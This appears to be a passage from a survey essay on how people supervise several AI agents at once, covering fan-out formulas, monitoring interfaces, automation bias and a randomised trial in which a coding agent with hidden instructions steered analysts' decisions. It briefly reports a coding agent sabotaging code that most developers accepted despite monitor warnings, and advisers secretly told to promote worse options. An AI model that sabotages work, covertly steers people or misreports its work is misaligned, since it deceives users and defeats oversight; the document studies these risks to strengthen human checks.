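A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could increase it by making the robot slower. The robot could be left alone for longer because it would take more time to reach its next obstacle, but it would get less done.

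Adding robots also brings diminishing returns at some point. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots people could use, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) puts the limit they found at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that the limit depended heavily on the task, so eight is not a general rule for robots, let alone for software agents.

### Recovering context and waiting in line

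The 4 minutes in the example include more than typing a reply. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and telling it. They think understanding the situation, which they call context acquisition, probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. It also takes longer as the number of robots grows, since the person has more to remember. If it adds 2 minutes to each visit, the user in the example can manage only four agents.

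*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to the fan-out formula, which becomes neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. Waiting time includes both the time a drone waits because its operator is busy with another drone and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

The table applies these changes to the invented example.

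| Situation | Calculation | Agents the user can manage |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 20 ÷ 4 + 1 | 6 |
| Each visit takes 2 minutes longer, to recover context | 20 ÷ 6 + 1 | 4 |
| Each agent also waits 4 minutes for the user | 20 ÷ (6 + 4) + 1 | 3 |
| No delays, but a cautious user returns after 8 minutes | 8 ÷ 4 + 1 | 3 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones on a military mission. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. When the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction still fell by 36%.

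They also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The user with six agents is busy all the time. Staying below 70% would limit that user to four agents, even without delays.

The last row of the table concerns trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage. The number people managed fell further below the potential number as the gap between the operator's belief and the robot's ability grew. A user who misjudges how long an agent can work alone may waste attention by checking on it too early, or may return too late and find that it has spent half an hour on the wrong task.

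Judging this is probably harder with software agents than with the simplest robots in these studies, which stopped when they met an obstacle. An agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing files that look fine, so its neglect time can end without the agent or the user detecting it.

### How developers supervise several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Running three sessions at a time was most common, though one person had sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. They usually started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. But one participant who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

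The interviewees kept track of their agents with extra monitors, notes and homemade dashboards. They still missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption. These problems cause the same delays that lower fan-out in the formula.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside a developer's existing agents. Before the work starts, a planning screen shows which tasks depend on others, so that the developer can keep two agents from editing the same code. A logger records what each agent does. A dashboard shows every agent's state, marks those that need input, and summarises each one for a developer who has lost track of it.

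Sixteen developers worked on similar sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also said that keeping track took less effort and that they switched contexts less, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. A study of 16 people could have missed a modest improvement, though Long and colleagues' explanation is convincing. A dashboard can show a developer that an agent is stuck on the login page, but the developer has to look at the code to correct it. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick route from the overview to the code. Without one, a higher fan-out may only mean that people start more work than they can properly check.

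### Signals from an agent in the background

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, concentrated on someone with one agent and other work to do. Their prototype communicates differently depending on where the user's attention is:

- **While the user works on something else**, a small window shows a one-sentence status, a picture of the agent's screen and a colour. A second model compares the screen before and after each action. The window turns from green to yellow after more than three consecutive errors, then to orange, and finally to red after more than eight, when Sidekick pauses the agent.
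- **When the user returns**, the agent stays paused while Sidekick plays a narrated replay of what it has done. The user can choose a text summary instead. Colours on the screen then distinguish recent actions from older ones.
- **While the user watches**, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click and keystroke on the screen, with matching sounds.

Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two random mistakes in each column of 16 marks. A correct mark earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so participants had good reason to check the agent's work.

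Each person completed eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both jobs by hand in two sessions. In the other six they had the agent and used either an ordinary chat window, the chat window plus a small text panel that never changed colour, or Sidekick.

| Average per session | By hand | Chat only | Chat and text panel | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
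| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Task switches | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent checking, per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Reported workload | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

People left significantly fewer errors in the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with either alternative. They did about equally well at arithmetic in all three versions, and the differences in switching and checking time were not significant. So they seem to have used roughly the same amount of attention more effectively. However, Sidekick's advantage over the plain chat in total score fell just short of significance.

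The text panel did no better than the chat window, and participants did not score significantly higher with it than when working by hand. One participant said its constant colour "made it seem everything was fine". Others couldn't read it and calculate at the same time.

Sidekick's own colours have a similar weakness. They depend on the number of consecutive errors, which suits an agent that keeps clicking the wrong button. An agent that deletes the wrong folder makes only one error, and the window could stay green. Two wrong marks in a column would not have turned the window yellow by themselves either, so the replay and the other displays probably account for part of the improvement. The experiment can't show how much each feature contributed because it tested them all together.

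Some participants found Sidekick distracting and preferred the plain chat. The sessions were also short and involved one agent, one simple task and mistakes that people had good reason to expect. The results support ambient signals for repetitive work, but they don't show how well someone would manage five agents over an afternoon, when five narrated replays could themselves become a burden.

### One place to return to

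Someone who comes back to an agent after an hour usually has to search a long conversation for the current state of the work, and any change requires another message. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that a continuing task should instead have its own view, which remains available whether or not a conversation is open.

The view draws on a single record of the task's goal, its constraints, its current state, the actions available and the history so far. Users can *check* the state without giving an instruction, *adjust* something with an existing control, such as a pause button, or *delegate* again by changing the goal in ordinary language. Any question from the agent appears in the same place and stays attached to the task.

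For the Lisbon trip, the view might read "Flight moved to Tuesday. Hotel charges €70 to change the booking; total would be €190", with buttons to accept, refuse or pause. A user returning from a meeting could answer without reading through the agent's flight search. They could also type "try a different hotel", and the agent would revise the same task instead of starting another.

Jin and colleagues want controls to keep their meaning and position as the task changes. If a user asks for jazz instead of quiet background music, the agent has to choose new tracks, but the pause button can stay where it was. When an action is no longer possible, the view should show that and not give the old button a new function. When the agent can't establish the current state, the view should show that too.

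The desktop prototype Orvlet reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without use. Pointing at the label opens a card with details and controls. A question from the agent stays at the edge until the user reads or dismisses it, and doesn't take over the keyboard.

The evidence for this design is thin, because Jin and colleagues describe working examples but report no test with users. Their examples include playing music, running a countdown and comparing two share prices, all tasks in which an unnoticed mistake does little harm. A fading label seems right for music but risky for an agent that is about to pay for something. The single task view is the stronger part of the proposal because it would help people recover context faster, which matters in every version of the fan-out formula.

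### Which request comes first

When several agents need attention, someone or something has to choose the order. Olsen and Goodrich compared three ways to choose it for robots, each of which can fail. Jin and colleagues discuss a fourth, batching.

| Method | Why it helps | How it can hide the request that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Visit each agent in turn | The user doesn't have to choose, and also sees agents that haven't asked for help | An urgent request waits for its turn |
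| The user picks from a list | The user knows which tasks are important | Finding the right one takes longer as the list grows |
| Software ranks agents by need | The user goes straight to one agent | A poor measure of need keeps promoting the wrong agent |
| Software groups requests into batches | The user has fewer interruptions | A deadline can pass before the next batch |

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the first and third methods with a security guard. If the cameras appear on the guard's screen in turn, a fast intruder can slip past between views. If the software picks the camera with the most movement, the guard will see waving trees on a windy night. Similarly, software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep sending the operator to one with a broken wheel, even though it may be best to abandon it.

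It is safer to rank agents for attention by facts that ordinary software can supply, such as when a fare expires, whether the next action is reversible, and whether other agents are waiting for the answer. Repeated failures on the same test are a weaker basis for ranking, and so are an agent's own claims of urgency, which can be unreliable.

Batching works for questions that can wait. It also reduces the number of separate prompts, which may delay approval fatigue. But if the Lisbon agent's fare expires at 3:20 and the next batch arrives at 4:00, the user's answer will come too late. Jin and colleagues suggest a quiet display for questions that can wait and a stronger signal for urgent ones, but they consider coordinating requests across several tasks unsolved.

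Horvitz's calculation assigned a fixed penalty, *c*, to asking the user a question. When five agents share one user, a needless question from one agent also delays the answers to the other four, so the penalty rises with the number of agents. Designers could have agents ask less often, but only where a wrong guess is easy to correct. For other tasks, it is safer to run fewer agents.

Methods that sort requests also miss agents that make none. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, drones waited mainly because operators hadn't noticed they needed attention, and an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing sends no request. A sensible interface might therefore rank requests by deadline and possible harm, keep lower-ranked ones visible with their waiting times, and occasionally prompt the user to check each silent agent.

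Even a clear warning may not stop developers from accepting sabotaged code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect a coding agent's sabotage. When a monitoring system warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the malicious code, explaining that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

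## Checking finished work and keeping one's own judgment

People who book a flight themselves see the other fares while choosing. If an agent books the Lisbon flight, the user sees only a confirmation for a non-refundable fare at €120 extra, which looks fine. One of the other two flights might have been refundable for €135 extra. Many travellers would have paid the additional €15, but the confirmation doesn't show that there was a choice.

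A reviewer can look for mistakes in what the agent chose but has to imagine the options it rejected. For example, someone writing a spreadsheet formula for an average has to decide whether to skip blank cells or count them as zeros, but a reviewer who sees only the average can't tell which the agent did.

### Automation bias and lost practice

People also tend to accept what a machine gives them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People miss problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. Researchers first found both errors in settings such as aviation, and newer studies have found automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

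Even skilled people can do worse work when they use an automated aid. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about automated industrial processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise and to step in when the automation fails. But people learn how to step in by doing the routine work, so the better the automation, the less practice they get. They also need more skill than before, because they take over only when something unusual happens.

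Programmers who use agents describe something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI talked about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Another checked the agent's work at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing well.

### When faulty code passes the tests

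Pattie Maes, who argued for delegation in the 1997 debate, co-authored that study. In its main experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, an error made it fail the supplied tests. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

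Participants readily found the errors that made a test fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors, which made no test fail. In 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking people whether they were sure would have caught few of these errors. Their reports of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they caught it, and only one said the opposite.

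People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is probably the time it took to fix the error, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others.

Programming ability mattered more than experience with agents for fixing silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often delegated work to AI did no better than people who rarely did. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument.

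A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed test, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to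 break the task down and examine the agent's work, even if that meant finishing less.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A test can expose a wrong formula, but much expert work consists of choices that can't be tested. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), companies usually assume that the expert still makes those choices while the agent writes code and offers advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

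Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour on a task for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worthwhile, but the board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and then give a recommendation.

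| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
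| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

Each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With a threshold of 3–4%, these choices could determine the recommendation.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions.

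The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's preference had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical decisions that matched the agent's preference | 86%, against 50% by chance |
| Effect of the preference on analytical decisions | 72 percentage points (p < 0.001) |
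| Effect on abandoning a position already taken | 53 points (p < 0.001) |
| Effect on the final recommendation | 17 points (p = 0.069) |
| Effect on recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | 23 points (p = 0.110) |
| Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Analysts who mentioned the agent in any answer | 15% |
| Analysts who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

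The first two rows describe the same behaviour. If analysts choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 percentage points.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial was less able to detect an effect on the recommendation. The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an analysis not planned in advance, the agent's four randomly assigned analytical preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

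The agent could sway analysts without deceiving them. According to KIberblick, in 77% of decisions it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

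The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain why so few mentioned the AI agent. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average. They based their valuations on a manipulated asking price as much as students did, but largely denied it, while the students admitted it. In the trial with the analysts, experience, education and low trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

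### Following the agent is not always a mistake

Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. It also does not measure *overreliance*, a term researchers normally use for accepting wrong advice. An analyst with no strong opinion about how to weight farms might reasonably have left the choice to the agent.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in September 2026, in which 233 people discussed personal decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, with AI advisers. Each decision had one best option under the stated constraints, but some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. Those advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and large majorities still called them helpful. The influence was harmful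 here because the advice was bad, whereas Anthropic's analysts were following one of two reasonable suggestions.

AI may even have improved the analysts' technical work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses with AI and 55% of those without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

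The analysts did lose some independence. A board that receives a signed report assumes an expert has weighed the alternatives, when a coin flip may have settled most of them. In ordinary use, the agent's own preferences replace the coin flip. When the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten companies that used it could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for ten separate confirmations.

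Independent human judgment has its own biases, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a study in which researchers' beliefs about immigration strongly influenced their statistical results. Instructing two coding agents to hold such a belief did not detectably shift their results. Using an agent could therefore remove one person's bias from an analysis while leaving everyone who uses it with the same mistakes.

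The trial has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The agent was instructed to take a side, so 86% is probably higher than the rate in everyday work. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of data analysis experience. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic sells the agent but had little commercial reason to exaggerate this finding.

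### A spreadsheet agent that stops at each decision

If people miss the decisions hidden in a finished result, an agent could show them each decision as it makes it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an Excel add-in that does this.

An earlier, simpler version paused after every step and highlighted the cells it had changed. Eight people used it to plan orders for a food warehouse. They liked following the work in steps, but five hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps. Several also wanted to see the formulas because they couldn't tell from a large block of highlighted cells how the agent had calculated the values.

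PISTA pauses only when it changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows the formula, its input cells and the reason for the step. The user can ask a question or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later work, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can compare the two.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and a similar one with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

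| Average per participant | PISTA | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected, by the user or the tool | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

With PISTA, people explained more of the agent's steps and more of the reasoning behind its formulas, which was the only clearly significant improvement. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly better, and the count of detected problems includes some that PISTA itself pointed out.

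Greater understanding also came with greater trust. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That is worrying because the average spreadsheet met only about half of its requirements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises the same concern about people who help design an agent that will represent them.

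Anthropic's trial gives another reason not to treat a feeling of ownership as evidence of oversight. Its analysts were also present throughout the work, and more than half felt the recommendation was mainly their own.

### Taking part or reviewing better

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. Their experiment can't support the conclusion about review, because no participant had a good tool for reviewing finished work. The stripped-down agent offered only a summary.

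In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool, Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. The user can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people reviewed runs that contained a mistake, either in the original request or in the agent's work. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

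The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the structure of the work. In one run, the news articles meant for a Slack channel and those meant for a spreadsheet were mixed up in the request. Five of six people noticed the mistake with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. The diagram helped less when an agent screening job applicants treated a fictional place as a real location in Europe. All the steps were in the right order, so the reviewer had to question one word in a CV to catch the mistake.

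Better review can therefore help considerably. But every run in this experiment contained a mistake, so a person who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how often the diagram would lead someone to reject good work.

No experiment here compares participation directly with better review, and Sabouri and colleagues don't report how long people took with PISTA. The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of how much of the user's attention participation could take. With 4 minutes of review after every 20 minutes of work, one person could manage six agents. If each agent instead pauses every 2 minutes for 1 minute of attention, the limit falls to 2 ÷ 1 + 1 = 3, and a 20-minute run takes 10 minutes of the user's time. If the user also needs 2 minutes to recover the context at each pause, the limit is 2 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 1.7, which in practice means one agent.

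These numbers are invented, but they show why few people will follow every step of a long run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking has to take less effort than accepting work uncritically, and warns that nearly all the evidence it uses on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Participation makes most sense for irreversible actions and for decisions that shape all later work, such as how to measure productivity, while review can handle much of the rest.

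### Ways to keep an independent check

Researchers and practitioners suggest several remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view before seeing the agent's | Asking people to think before accepting AI advice has reduced overreliance | People may still switch, and they dislike the extra effort |
| Show the case for each alternative | None in Anthropic's trial, which proposes it | The agent can argue better for the option it prefers |
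| Compare the result with independent evidence | Reviewers who did this were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output | It can't settle a choice between two defensible options |
| Check a random sample | None in these studies, though the chance of finding an error is easy to calculate | It can miss rare errors |

**Recording a view first** would probably help only partly, because many analysts in the trial gave up their position when the agent disagreed. It would at least show that they had changed their minds, which their explanations mostly didn't. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, but people preferred the easier systems that gave them worse results. A company may therefore have to require this step for the few decisions where it wants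 a second opinion.

**Showing alternatives** addresses what the agent in the trial left out. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends a standing instruction for the agent to state its choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently. Before he signs an analysis, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change its conclusion. This check seems the most useful part of the advice, because software can recalculate the farm estimate with each measure of productivity, and the board needs to know if the recommendation changes.

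**Independent evidence** is most useful when it covers the requirement that matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, passing tests reassured people about code that was wrong, but a test of the missing requirement would have exposed the error. Wu and colleagues' reviewers did best when they compared several sources, such as the output, the original request and the input files. The reviewers chose how to check, though, so the more careful people may simply have checked in more ways. An agent's final report is not an independent source, since it may be false.

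**Sampling** suits work with many similar parts. When the wholesaler's agent raised 400 prices by 30% instead of 3%, checking any one of them would have revealed the mistake. If only 40 had been wrong, a random sample of 20 would have included at least one about 88% of the time. With four wrong prices, the chance would have fallen to about 19%, and the employee would have had to check around 210 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

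For judgment calls, a company could give a sample of cases to a second analyst who hasn't seen the agent's work, then compare the two recommendations. This would show how much the agent influences the company's decisions. It would also give people regular practice doing the work themselves, which Bainbridge's argument suggests they will need when the agent fails.
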